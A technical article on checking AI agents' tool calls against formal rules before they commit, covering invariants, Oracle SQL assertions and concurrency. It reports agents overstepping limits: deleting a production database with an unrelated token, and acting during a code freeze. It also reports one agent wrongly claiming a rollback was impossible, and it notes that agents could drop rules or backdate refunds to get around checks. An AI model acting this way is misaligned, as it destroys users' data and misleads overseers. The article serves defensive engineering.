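# Formal verification of AI agents' actions before they take effect in production software

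## What it means to verify an agent's action before it takes effect

Formal verification of an AI agent's actions means checking each change the agent proposes against formally stated rules before the change takes effect. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and issuing tool calls. A tool call is one request, with its arguments, to a program, database or service. Companies now let agents write to live databases, alter cloud infrastructure and operate business software, so a mistaken tool call can do real damage within seconds. Most of the techniques for preventing this are older than agents and come from database design, access control and the study of how to prove properties of programs.

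### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try changes out. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of persistent storage, on Railway, the cloud hosting provider that held the database. The deletion required an API token, a string that authenticates requests to a service's programming interface, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains.

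The agent then sent a single request, which named the operation volumeDelete and gave a volume's identifier. The deletion took nine seconds, by Crane's account. The volume held the production database and its backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

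Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the core of this account. He writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called volumeDelete on a production volume, and that the API ran the deletion at once. The same deletion through Railway's web dashboard would have waited 48 hours. Railway recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which reproduces Crane's post of 27 April announcing the recovery. The release described in Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) added the same 48-hour wait to volume deletions through the API.

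Both main witnesses have an interest in defending their own conduct, and Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the nine-second timing. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* attributes such details to him, and other coverage mostly repeats them. Crane also published a long explanation that the agent wrote when he asked why it had deleted the volume, including a list of the rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence about causes because a language model generated it afterwards in answer to a pointed question, and it is not a log of what led to the call.

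The accounts also conflict. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every one was in effect an administrator's key. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and a separate permission scheme for third-party apps. He blames a creation flow that made the broadest token the easiest to get. Both may be partly right. The project tokens he describes limit which project and environment a holder can reach, but he mentions none that would have limited the holder to changing domains. Crane also believed the backups were gone, while Abdelwahab wrote that a cascading delete made them "look unavailable" and that Railway keeps disaster backups offsite.

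Press reports differ on whether the data was recovered. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treated about three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover it. Both accounts match Crane's first post but conflict with his and Railway's later announcements. A legal commentary on Mondaq correctly reports the recovery but calls the delete request unauthenticated, which cannot be correct because the command Crane published includes the token.

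### States, actions and invariants

The state of a system is its data and resources at one moment. For Railway, that includes which volumes exist, which environment each one serves, what they contain and where their backups are. An action changes that state, and commit is when a proposed change takes effect and becomes visible to others. Railway's API, as it stood in April, committed requests almost immediately, so there was no time for anything to examine the deletion before it took effect.

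An invariant is a formally stated condition that must hold in every committed state. The full set of invariants and other rules, in formal language, is the specification. Write I for an invariant, s for the state before an action and s′ for the state after it. The basic condition on the action is then:

If I holds in s, and the action leads from s to s′, then I must hold in s′.

Suppose I holds in the system's starting state and every possible action meets the condition. Then I holds after one action, therefore after two, and so on through every state the system can reach. The argument doesn't require predicting which actions an agent will choose or in what order, but it fails if even one possible action doesn't meet the condition.

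If a bank account has a balance b of 100 and the invariant b ≥ 0, withdrawing 30 leaves 70 and the invariant holds. This result applies only to that withdrawal, because withdrawing 30 from a balance of 20 would leave −10. The operation "subtract 30" therefore does not preserve the invariant for every balance that satisfies it.

We can work backwards from the invariant to find when a withdrawal of 30 preserves it. If the current balance is b, the new balance is b − 30. The invariant requires the new balance to be at least zero, so b must be at least 30. For a withdrawal of any amount w, the condition is b ≥ w. Computer scientists call this the weakest precondition of the action for that invariant, a term Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s. It holds in exactly those states from which the action preserves the invariant. "Weakest" means that it excludes no state unnecessarily. The condition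 b ≥ 50 would also ensure that a withdrawal of 30 preserves the invariant, but it would needlessly block a customer with a balance of 40 from making it.

The checker is the program outside the agent that admits or refuses a proposed change. It is sound if it never admits a change that violates the specification. It makes a false refusal when it refuses a change that would not have violated the specification. For withdrawals of 30, a checker that tests b ≥ 50 is sound but makes false refusals, one that tests only b ≥ 0 is unsound, and one that tests b ≥ 30 is sound and makes no false refusals. A checker that refuses everything is also sound, so soundness alone does not make a checker useful.

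A check is also sound only relative to its specification. If an agent withdraws −500 from the account, the test b ≥ w passes because the balance of 100 is greater than −500, and the balance rises to 600. The invariant still holds, but the bank has lost 500. The checker could not reject the withdrawal because the specification had no rule that w must be positive.

### Three strengths of check

The weakest useful check evaluates a rule on the request alone, where evaluating a rule means computing whether one given change or state satisfies it. The check uses the operation, its arguments and usually the identity of the requester. Request checks are fast and simple, and they are exactly right when the rule concerns only the request, as in "this token may change domains and do nothing else". When the invariant depends on the state, they have to be either unsound or very strict. For example, a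 rule that caps withdrawals at 50 allows a withdrawal of 30 from a balance of 20, because the balance is not in the request. To protect b ≥ 0, where b is the balance, without reading b, the rule would have to refuse every positive withdrawal, because any positive amount exceeds some permitted balance.

A next-state check reads the current state, predicts the state the action would produce, and checks whether the invariant holds there. In the example, it computes 100 − 30 = 70 and allows the withdrawal because 70 ≥ 0. For an action with only one possible outcome, this gives the same verdict as evaluating the weakest precondition in the current state. Database constraints work this way, as do policy checks on a Terraform plan, which lists the resources that the infrastructure tool Terraform would create, change or delete. The verdict can be wrong if the prediction is wrong, and it may no longer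 hold if something else alters the state between check and commit. It also covers only one change, so the next withdrawal needs its own check.

A proof shows that a rule holds for every input or execution that a model allows. With a guard, the withdrawal becomes "if b ≥ w, subtract w, otherwise do nothing". For any balance b ≥ 0 and any w, if the guard is true, the new balance b − w is at least zero. If the guard is false, the balance does not change. The invariant holds in both cases, so the proof covers infinitely many withdrawals.

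Real operations have too many cases to reason through by hand, so engineers use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data true. To prove an invariant, they use the solver to search for a violation. For the guarded withdrawal, the solver checks whether any values satisfy b ≥ 0, b ≥ w and b − w < 0. None do, which proves that the withdrawal preserves the invariant. Without the guard, the solver checks only b ≥ 0 and b − w < 0, and it returns an example such as b = 20, w = 30, which shows how the operation fails. On hard formulas, a solver may stop without an answer. A checker that refuses the action in those cases stays sound but produces more false refusals.

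The words "that a model allows" matter because a proof about a model may not hold for the real program. The proof above assumes whole numbers of any size, but many programs store numbers in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647. In such a program, a withdrawal of −2,147,483,647 from a balance of 100 passes the guard, and the balance can wrap around to a large negative number, even though the proof is correct for its model.

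Strictly speaking, only proof is formal verification, but people use the name for all three, so it's worth asking which one is meant. A product that "formally verifies" each tool call may be checking the request against a precisely written rule. That can be a good control, but it establishes nothing about requests it hasn't yet seen.

### Safety and liveness

All the invariants so far are safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. A liveness property requires that something good or necessary eventually happens. The distinction goes back to Leslie Lamport's work on parallel programs in the 1970s, and it matters here because a checker can refuse an action but cannot make one occur.

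A system violates a safety property at a definite moment, through a specific action that a checker can refuse beforehand. A liveness property requires only that something eventually happen, so there is no moment at which it has been violated. An example is "Railway eventually restores any database that a customer deletes by mistake". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer on whether recovery was possible, but the property still held because the database could be recovered later, and it was. Adding the deadline "within 24 hours" would turn the requirement into a safety property, which Railway would have violated when the 24 hours ran out. A checker still could not have enforced it, because refusing a tool call would not have restored the database.

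A checker that rejects every change preserves any safety invariant that held at the start, but it also blocks the changes needed to complete the agent's task. Teams therefore also need some liveness, meaning a guarantee that required things eventually happen. That guarantee has to come from something other than the checker, which is one of several limits of enforcement before commit.

### Why every route must pass through the checker

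Reasoning from one good state to the next covers a system only if it covers all of the system's actions. Railway had protections against hasty deletion well before April 2026. The dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, and a feature called staged changes showed users a list of modifications to review before deployment. The API had neither protection. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* having deleted the wrong one of two database volumes with the same API operation. A Railway employee replied that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The customer did not mention an agent. The gap was dangerous for people too, and an agent that writes its own API requests was likely to find it.

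Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to tools. He argues that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That may be true of an agent that has only this server. But the PocketOS agent also had a command line and a token on disk, so the server's predefined tools would not have stopped it. Either the checker has to run inside the service that owns the resource, where it can check every request, or the agent must have no access to credentials that work without the checker.

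Crane asks for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Commenters on Hacker News doubted that an ordinary confirmation step would have helped, because an agent intent on finishing its task would answer yes, and if deletion took two calls it would make both. One of them described a stricter design from their own work. A dangerous request first performs a dry run, which returns a list of the resources it would delete and a random code. The change goes ahead only when a second request presents the code, and if the resources change in between, the approval is no longer valid. This is close to a next-state check, except that the dry run only predicts the next state. A person or program other than the agent still has to compare the prediction with a rule.

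Instructions in a prompt are part of the input from which the model produces its next tool call. They can make a bad call less likely, but they are not a check, because no separate step compares the finished call with the instruction and blocks it if the two conflict. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". The software writer Jack Vanlightly describes an earlier case in which an agent made by the company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, after Lemkin had told it to touch nothing. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. In *Poll*, Herb Sutter wrote that he regularly hears of agents that issue tool calls after being explicitly told to take no action. These reports are anecdotal and don't show how often this happens, but one counterexample is enough to show that an instruction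 does not enforce anything.

The rule in the PocketOS prompt was also too narrow. As the agent quoted it afterwards, it forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is the tool developers use to track versions of their code, and a call to delete a storage volume is not a git command, so a sound checker that enforced the rule literally would have allowed the call.

### What a check would have needed to know

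A better rule for PocketOS is "no production volume is deleted unless a restorable copy exists elsewhere". As it stands this describes an action, and an invariant has to describe a state. One way to restate it is:

Every volume that has ever held production data either still exists or has a restorable copy stored outside that volume.

The words "has ever held" are necessary. If the invariant covered only the volumes that exist now, it would no longer apply to v once v was deleted, and it would hold trivially whatever had been lost. The restated version also forbids deleting the last copy of v after v is gone, which the original sentence would have allowed.

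A sound checker could still have admitted the PocketOS deletion, because either of two backups satisfied the rule as written. Crane had a restorable copy that was three months old, and Railway, by Abdelwahab's account, had disaster backups offsite. But PocketOS needed a recent copy that it could restore itself, without waiting days for its provider. The invariant should therefore require a copy less than, say, 24 hours old that the customer can restore unaided. Based on Crane's description of the backups, the deletion violates the rule with that addition.

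A request check would have had very little information, because the request contained only a token, the operation's name and a volume identifier. It did not include whether the volume served staging or production, or anything about backups. The check could still have refused the call if it had access to a record of the token's purpose, since the token was for managing domains, which does not involve deleting storage. Refusing all volume deletions by agents would also have saved the database, but it would have wrongly blocked agents from deleting scratch volumes.

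A next-state check would also have had to look up which environments the volume served. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, the "volume in a specific environment", so an identifier that an agent finds in staging may not belong to staging alone. The check would have needed a list of the backups, with their ages and locations. Most importantly, it would have needed a correct model of volumeDelete. Railway's *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". If the checker's model had omitted this rule, it would have predicted that the backups would survive, and it would have allowed the call if one of them was recent. With the rule included, the checker would have predicted that no recent copy of the production volume would remain, and it would have rejected the call.

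A proof would not have required any knowledge of PocketOS. It would have to show that volumeDelete preserves the invariant for every volume, every token and every arrangement of backups, which requires a formal model of the code that handles the request. With Railway's API as it was in April, the proof would have failed, and an SMT solver would have returned a familiar counterexample, a production volume whose only recent backups are stored inside it. Railway could have learned this before any agent used the service. But a failed proof does not block any calls, so engineers would still have to add a guard. The guard here is the weakest precondition, which is that the volume has never held production data or that a recent copy the customer can restore already exists outside it.

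Railway changed the effect of the delete operation instead of guarding it. A deleted volume now survives for 48 hours, so v still exists right after the call and the invariant holds. In effect, the deletion commits in two stages. The volume freezes at once, and Railway destroys the data two days later. Until then, a workspace administrator can restore the volume through a link that Railway sends by email, as a reply in the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* explains.

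While a volume is waiting to be removed, its state is easy to misread. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the customer meirelon saw deleted volumes still on the list, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. A checker could make a similar but more harmful mistake if it counted a volume already queued for deletion as the safe copy of another one. The final removal is also an action, so it needs the same check as the original call. Railway describes a 48-hour waiting period and an emailed link, but no test at the end for whether another copy exists, and the data is deleted if nobody acts on the email in time.

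## Oracle's SQL assertions: checking a database transaction before commit

A relational database is well suited to next-state checks because it holds the current state, makes each change itself and controls when changes commit. It stores data in tables of rows and columns, which programs read and change using a language called SQL. Programs group SQL statements into transactions, whose statements commit together. If a transaction fails, the database rolls it back, undoing all its statements. A database can therefore make an agent's change, check the result and still discard it.

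### What ordinary constraints cover

The simplest declared rules apply to one row at a time. A CHECK constraint is a condition, such as "balance ≥ 0", that every row of a table must meet. The database must be able to evaluate the condition using only the row being inserted or updated. According to Oracle's *Maintaining Data Integrity in Database Applications*, the condition therefore cannot query other rows, read the current date or call a user-defined function.

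A constraint can accept invalid data when a value is missing. SQL marks a missing value with a null, and comparing anything with a null gives a third truth value, unknown. A constraint rejects a row only if the condition is false. Oracle gives the example of a rule that an employee's salary must be above zero or the commission at least zero. A row with no salary and a commission of −5 passes, because "unknown or false" is unknown. Declaring both columns NOT NULL prevents this.

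Other constraints compare rows in fixed ways. A primary key or a UNIQUE constraint prevents two rows from sharing a value, such as a team number. A foreign key requires a value in one table to exist in another, so that every player belongs to a team in the teams table. It works in only one direction, so it does not stop a user from creating a team without players.

Many business rules fit none of these forms. In Oracle's example of a quiz application, users may answer a question only while it is live, but the answers and opening times are in separate tables. Developers used to enforce such a rule in application code or with a trigger, a procedure that the database runs whenever a statement changes a table. Application code doesn't check changes made by other programs that write to the same tables, including an agent with its own connection. Triggers do, but *SQL Assertions / Declarative multi-row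 constraints* (Koppelaars, 2016) calls triggers that enforce rules across rows "notoriously complex and error-prone". One reason is that a query inside a trigger can miss changes that other transactions have made but not yet committed.

### Why databases went without assertions

SQL-92, the 1992 SQL standard, already contained a general solution: the assertion, a condition over any number of rows and tables that the database must keep true. Koppelaars asked Oracle's customers in a 2016 post whether they wanted assertions, and Oracle first shipped them in release 23.26.1 of its database, which was out by January 2026. The developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, have publicly discussed assertions since 2013 but have not added them.

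Eisentraut (2013), in *[PATCH] SQL assertions prototype*, posted code that reran an assertion's query after changes. Simon Riggs objected that re-checking every row would make the feature unusable on sensible amounts of data. Heikki Linnakangas raised a harder problem. If a table must keep at least one row and has two, two transactions running at the same time can each delete a different row, and both pass because neither check accounts for the other deletion. The developers' main remedy was to run transactions at the SERIALIZABLE isolation level, which makes concurrent transactions behave as if they ran one after another.

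In *Implementing SQL ASSERTION*, Wildish (2015) addressed the performance problem by working out which statements could break a given assertion, so that the database could skip the check after any other statement. He relied on the SERIALIZABLE isolation level to handle concurrency. When a colleague suggested making that level PostgreSQL's default, Robert Haas replied that old results suggested one read-only benchmark could run up to ten times slower, and that applications would need code to retry failed transactions. Wildish's patch, listed for review as *Implement ASSERTIONs per the SQL standard* (2018), was returned to him with feedback in January 2019.

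In February 2026, Magueta proposed the feature again in *CREATE ASSERTION*, citing Oracle's release. Tom Lane, another PostgreSQL developer, replied, "Everyone who has looked at that has run away screaming." His reasons were performance, complexity and deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other indefinitely. He also pointed out that, as he read the standard, anyone allowed to read a table could block updates to it by creating an assertion that the updates would violate.

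Oracle addresses each of these objections. For permissions, Oracle's *CREATE ASSERTION* describes a separate privilege, ASSERTION REFERENCES, which a user needs before writing a rule about someone else's tables. For concurrency, Koppelaars, Oriol and colleagues, in *UQJG*, designed locks that delay only transactions that could together break a rule. For performance, Oracle re-checks only what a change could have affected.

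### Every team must have a player

Oracle demonstrates assertions on two tables, teams and players, in which every player has a mandatory foreign key to a team. The rule to add is that every team has at least one player:

∀ t ∈ teams, ∃ p ∈ players such that p.team_id = t.team_id

Standard SQL can express "there exists" but has no direct "for all". Programmers therefore write a double negative, that no team exists for which no player exists. Oracle added a form that avoids this, ALL … SATISFY, which works only inside assertions:

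```sql
create assertion team_has_player check (
  all (select team_id from teams) t
  satisfy (exists (
    select 1 from players p where p.team_id = t.team_id)))
deferrable initially deferred;
```

The last line postpones the check until commit. By default, the database checks an assertion after each statement, which would make it impossible to create a team here. If a user inserted team 1 first, the database would reject the statement with error ORA-08601 and the assertion's name, because the team would have no players yet. Inserting the player first would also fail, because the foreign key requires team 1 to exist.

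With the deferred check, inserting team 1 succeeds. If the user commits without adding a player, the database runs the check, finds the empty team and rolls back the entire transaction, including any other changes it made. It returns ORA-02091 for the rollback and ORA-08601 with the assertion's name. If the user inserts team 1 and then a player for that team before committing, the assertion holds and both rows become permanent. Deleting a team's last player also makes the commit fail, unless the same transaction adds another player to the team or deletes the team.

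Deferral doesn't weaken the rule, because the empty team exists only inside an uncommitted transaction.

Older releases can enforce the same rule with ordinary constraints if every team has a captain. The teams table gets a mandatory captain column and a foreign key to players that covers both the team and the player. If the key covered only the player, one player could be captain of several teams, including teams with no players of their own. With this design, nobody can remove a captain before naming a new one. The assertion avoids that step and can also cover only some of the teams, such as the active ones.

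### How the database validates an assertion

Running the assertion's full query after every change would be correct but slow. With 10,000 teams, the database would look for players in every team each time somebody added a new team. Oracle describes a shorter procedure that starts from the changed rows.

The database first copies those rows into internal temporary tables, one for each table in the assertion. It copies only the columns that the assertion uses, so renaming a team adds nothing to these tables. In *The Doctor's On-Call Shift solved with SQL Assertions*, Pachot traced an update and found that the database had stored the row twice, once with its old values and once with its new ones.

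The database next decides whether the change could break the rule. Part of the answer is known as soon as somebody creates the assertion. Adding a team or removing a player can break team_has_player, but removing a team or adding a player cannot. *Making SQL Assertions Work* (Koppelaars, 2025) calls this the polarity of a table. Guard queries then search the captured rows for relevant details. If an assertion says that no trainers work in Boston, adding a clerk there cannot violate it, so the database skips the check. Guard queries may trigger checks on harmless changes, which only takes extra time, but the check would be unsound if they skipped a change that violated the rule.

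If a check is necessary, the database puts the captured rows into the assertion in place of the full table. For new teams the validation query amounts to this:

```sql
select n.team_id from inserted_teams n
where not exists (
  select 1 from players p where p.team_id = n.team_id);
```

Any row the query returns is a violation. After a deletion from players, the query would instead check only the deleted players' teams for one with no players left. In both cases, the work depends mainly on how many rows changed, provided the database can find the matching rows quickly.

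The shortcut is valid only if the rule held before the change. If every team had a player before, only new teams and teams that have just lost a player can lack one now, so the database can ignore the rest. Wildish stated the same assumption about his PostgreSQL patch.

One change can require several validation queries. Oracle's example is a register of students and classes with two assertions. The first forbids a student's enrolments in the same class from overlapping in time, and the second requires the student to have completed the new class's prerequisites. Inserting one enrolment triggers three queries. Two come from the first assertion, because it compares the enrolments table with itself and the new row could be either member of an overlapping pair.

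### Indexes and existing data

An index is a sorted structure that lets the database find rows by value without reading the whole table. Validation queries join the captured rows to the ordinary tables, so the columns to index are those used in the joins and filters. Users can't index the internal temporary tables, but these usually hold only a few rows.

In the class register, the indexes that come with the primary key and the unique constraint are enough for occasional enrolments. One of the three queries also needs the end date, which isn't in the index, so the database has to fetch the table row. For bulk loads, Oracle suggests covering indexes, which contain every column a query needs. The database has to keep each additional index up to date, and adding the suggested ones would leave three similar indexes on the same table. Oracle therefore proposes extending the unique constraint's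 index instead of adding another.

In the teams example, Oracle may have to read the whole players table to check one new team unless somebody adds an index on that table's team_id column. It creates indexes automatically for primary keys and unique constraints, but not for foreign keys. Oracle claims that declared rules are faster than equivalent checks in application code, but its tuning guide gives no timings.

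Creating an assertion also takes time on large tables, because the database runs the full query and refuses to create the assertion if existing data violates it. With the NOVALIDATE option, the database checks only later changes, so a team that was already empty can go undetected as long as nobody changes the relevant rows. An administrator can check the old data later with ALTER ASSERTION … VALIDATE, and a column in Oracle's list of assertions shows whether this has happened.

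### What the language leaves out

Oracle's reference page lists nearly thirty SQL features that assertions cannot use. Some of the exclusions affect only the syntax of a rule, not whether it can be enforced. In *SQL Assertions, ANSI join, and ORA-08697*, Pachot set a limit on salary plus commission, with the two amounts in different tables. The assertion worked only when he wrote the join in the older style, without the standard JOIN keyword.

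The ban on aggregates, the functions that count or add up rows, is more serious. Pachot first used a count to write the rule "every shift has at least one doctor on call", and Oracle rejected it with error ORA-08661. Oracle accepted the rule when it was rewritten as a double negative, "there is no shift with no doctor on call". The first example in Koppelaars's 2016 post, that a company has at most one president, also used a count and is no longer valid as written. It can be restated as "no two different rows are both presidents". But "at most two" requires comparing three rows and "at most three" requires comparing four, so this method soon becomes impractical.

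Assertions cannot use outer joins, which keep rows that have no match in the other table. They also cannot call stored functions, even ones that always return the same result for the same input. A company whose discount policy is already in such a function would have to write the policy again as a plain condition.

An assertion also cannot refer to the current time. A rule that no ticket stays open for more than seven days could become false overnight, without any transaction for the database to reject. An assertion cannot refer to the current user either, so it cannot set a lower limit for agents than for people. That kind of rule has to rely on permissions or on a column that reliably records who made the change.

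EXISTS conditions can be nested three levels deep, or two inside ALL … SATISFY. The rule "every department has an employee without a criminal record" already reaches the limit. For some longer definitions, Oracle's *OCI-08680* advises splitting the rule into several assertions.

Finally, assertions work only at READ COMMITTED, Oracle's default isolation level, so an application that needs SERIALIZABLE cannot use them. The PostgreSQL developers, by contrast, had expected assertions to require SERIALIZABLE.

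### A daily limit on refunds

Suppose the operator of a customer service agent wants to cap the total amount refunded per day at 10,000. The full SQL standard can express this as one short assertion that no day's refunds total more than 10,000. Oracle doesn't support this assertion because it contains a sum. Comparing a few rows at a time can't enforce the cap either, since 10,001 refunds of 1 each would exceed it although no small group of them does.

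The usual way round is to store the total and put an ordinary row constraint on it:

```sql
create table refund_days (
  day    date primary key,
  total  number not null check (total between 0 and 10000));
```

A trigger on the refunds table adds each new refund to the total for its day, within the same transaction. If the day's total is 9,700, a refund of 250 raises it to 9,950 and passes. A further refund of 100 would raise it to 10,050, so the CHECK constraint fails and the database undoes the whole statement, including the new refund. A refund of 50 would still pass.

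The CHECK constraint guarantees that the stored total, T, is at most 10,000. The operator wants the real sum of the day's refunds, S, to be at most 10,000, which follows only if T = S. That equality depends on the trigger and can fail in several ways.

If the trigger only updates the day's row and nobody has created that row yet, the update changes nothing and reports no error, so the refund goes uncounted. A foreign key from refunds to refund_days prevents this. A negative refund of −5,000 would make room for another 5,000, so a constraint must require each amount to be positive. Amounts must also be NOT NULL. Without the two NOT NULL declarations, one missing amount would make the total null, the CHECK would evaluate to unknown, and every later refund that day would pass. The trigger also has to handle changes to existing refunds, such as raising one from 50 to 5,000 or moving it to another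 day. Finally, the trigger has to set the date itself. Otherwise an agent could get round the limit by dating a refund tomorrow, and neither a CHECK constraint nor an assertion could prevent this, because neither can compare a date with today's.

In the 2013 PostgreSQL discussion, Andrew Tipton suggested the database could do such bookkeeping itself by keeping the result of an assertion's query up to date and raising an error if the result ever contained a row. Oracle may also lift its restriction one day. The locking method that Koppelaars and colleagues published already covers some assertions with sums and counts.

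An assertion can replace the trigger's arithmetic if the refunds table stores, alongside each refund's amount a, its number n within the day and the day's running total r. For the first refund of the day, a row constraint requires r = a. For every later one, an assertion requires that refund n − 1 exists and that its running total plus a equals r. If each number occurs only once a day, every r must equal the true sum up to that point, and a CHECK that r is at most 10,000 enforces the limit. Oracle's published syntax appears to allow this, since it permits sums of columns from different rows. However, correcting an early refund means rewriting all the later ones of that day.

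### When the writer is an agent

The database runs the same check whoever wrote the SQL, and an agent cannot avoid it by persuasion. The check doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the program the agent connects through. It also applies to SQL that nobody anticipated, which matters more for agents than for applications with a fixed set of statements.

The agent can use the errors as feedback. ORA-08601 includes the name of the broken rule, and the agent can guess the repair from a name like team_has_player. The name matters because an agent on a separate account may not be able to read the rule. Oracle hides an assertion's definition from users who don't own it, even if they have access to one of its tables. Simple Oracle DBA's *Assertions used in arc-relationship* (2026) points out that the error is also the same whichever half of an "or" condition failed. Splitting a rule into two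 assertions makes the messages more precise.

The agent should check deferred rules before it commits. The statement SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE runs the postponed checks at once, and the resulting error identifies the rule that failed. The agent can then add the missing player and continue. If it goes straight to COMMIT and a check fails, the database rolls back the whole transaction, and the agent has to redo every step. The published demonstrations use SQL written by people and don't measure how often an agent makes the right repair. An agent could make a wrong one, such as inserting an invented player to clear the error.

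The agent's account must also lack the right to change the rule. A user with the CREATE ASSERTION privilege can alter and drop assertions in their own schema (the tables and other objects that belong to their account), so an agent that connects as the owner of the tables could disable the refund rule. Pachot found that the developer role Oracle recommends includes this privilege, which makes it easy to grant by accident. The older RESOURCE role does not include it. It is safer to give the agent a separate account that can read and write the rows it needs but owns nothing. For the refund limit, that account must not be able to write to refund_days directly, or the agent could set the total back to zero. Constraints also don't protect the storage volume beneath the database, where the PocketOS deletion happened.

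Even with correct permissions, the database accepts any wrong update that satisfies its constraints. A refund of 250 to the wrong customer satisfies the daily limit, and so does a refund for an order that did not arrive late. An agent can move a player to the wrong team as long as the old team keeps at least one player. It can also delete every player and team in a single transaction. The rule that every team must have a player would still hold, because ALL … SATISFY is true when there are no rows to check.

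## Concurrent changes: transactions that pass alone and break a rule together

Heikki Linnakangas objected to PostgreSQL assertions on the grounds that two transactions can each delete one of a table's last two rows, leaving it empty. The same objection applies to any check that predicts the next state. Each prediction is correct for the state it started from, but the first transaction changes that state before the second commits.

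### Two doctors and an empty shift

Suppose a hospital requires at least one doctor on call for every shift. Alice and Bob are both on call, and each asks to be released. The program that handles these requests counts the doctors on call and removes one only if there are at least two. As Ports and Grittner (2012) show in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, two correct runs of such a program can leave nobody on call:

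| Step | Alice's transaction | Bob's transaction | On call, as committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | counts two doctors | | Alice, Bob |
| 2 | | counts two doctors | Alice, Bob |
| 3 | takes Alice off call | | Alice, Bob |
| 4 | | takes Bob off call | Alice, Bob |
| 5 | commits | | Bob |
| 6 | | commits | nobody |

If the transactions had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have counted one doctor and stopped. Running them concurrently caused what database researchers call write skew, in which two transactions read the same data, change different parts of it, and together break a rule that each satisfies alone.

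The timeline is possible under snapshot isolation, where each transaction reads from a snapshot of the committed data taken before its first read. If two concurrent transactions change the same row, only one can commit, a rule that *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* calls first-committer-wins. First-committer-wins doesn't stop either transaction here because they change different rows.

Serializable execution rules out the timeline. Under the SQL standard's definition, which PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* quotes, concurrent serializable transactions must have the same effect as running them one at a time in some order. So if every transaction preserves an invariant when it runs alone, running them concurrently this way preserves it too.

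The names of isolation levels can mislead. Until release 9.1, PostgreSQL users who asked for SERIALIZABLE got snapshot isolation. Ports and Grittner wrote in 2012 that Oracle users still did. Pachot lists true serializable isolation as unavailable in Oracle. Amazon's distributed database Aurora DSQL offers only snapshot isolation, and *Aurora DSQL* (2026) acknowledges that write skew limits which business rules transactions can enforce there.

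Even a transaction that only reads can take part in an anomaly. In another of Ports and Grittner's examples, one transaction looks up the current batch number to file a receipt. Before it files the receipt, a second transaction closes the batch and a third reports the batch's total. The first then adds its receipt to the closed batch, so the reported total is wrong. Without the report, the outcome would have matched a serial order.

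### Preventing write skew

The traditional way to make execution serializable is two-phase locking, in which a transaction locks everything it reads or writes until it commits. Alice's transaction would hold a read lock on Bob's row, and Bob's transaction would hold one on Alice's row. Neither could make its update, so the database would have to abort one of them to break the deadlock.

PostgreSQL lets both transactions run on snapshots and tracks what they read. Alice's transaction read Bob's row as it was before his change, so it must come before Bob's in any serial order. By the same reasoning, Bob's must come before hers. No order satisfies both, so PostgreSQL aborts one of the two. It looks for two such dependencies in a row, which every cycle contains, rather than for the whole cycle. It therefore sometimes aborts a harmless transaction.

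The application then has to run the aborted transaction again. PostgreSQL reports these failures with the code 40001, as described in *Serialization Failure Handling*, so that programs can recognise them. The retry must repeat the count as well as the update. On the second attempt, the on-call program finds only one doctor on call and leaves that doctor on call.

On a benchmark that imitates an auction website, Ports and Grittner measured 435 requests per second under snapshot isolation, 422 under PostgreSQL's serializable level and 208 under two-phase locking. Serialization failures affected 0.004%, 0.03% and 0.76% of requests respectively. Ports and Grittner helped build the serializable level they were testing, and it suits a website's short transactions.

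Explicit locks achieve the same result at a weaker isolation level. Before counting, the program runs SELECT … FOR UPDATE on the rows of all doctors on the shift, or on one row that represents the shift. The second transaction waits for the first to commit, then counts one doctor. The waiting slows transactions, and the protection fails if any program omits the lock.

That is a serious weakness in a large system. The Wisconsin courts, where Grittner worked, had hundreds of tables, more than 20 full-time programmers and software that generated queries automatically, so they could not feasibly compare every transaction with every other one it might overlap. An agent that writes its own SQL adds transactions that nobody could have analysed in advance.

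With an Oracle assertion, the database does the locking. When Pachot ran the on-call example with one, Bob's update succeeded, and Alice's waited until he committed, then failed with the assertion's error. The lock was specific to the assertion and the shift number, so Oracle did not have to lock the whole table. In Pachot's test with salary and commission, the amounts were 1,000 and 100, and their sum was capped at 1,150. Two sessions each tried to add 42, one to the salary and the other to the commission. Either increase alone gives 1,142, but both together give 1,184, so Oracle refused the second. Programs don't have to take locks themselves, but the second session waits for as long as the first keeps its transaction open.

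### Rules that survive without coordination

Waiting slows a database most when its copies are far apart. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, estimated that servers in Virginia and Oregon that must agree on each commit can commit only about 12 conflicting transactions a second. They asked which invariants would still hold if each server checked changes only against its own copy and the servers merged their copies later.

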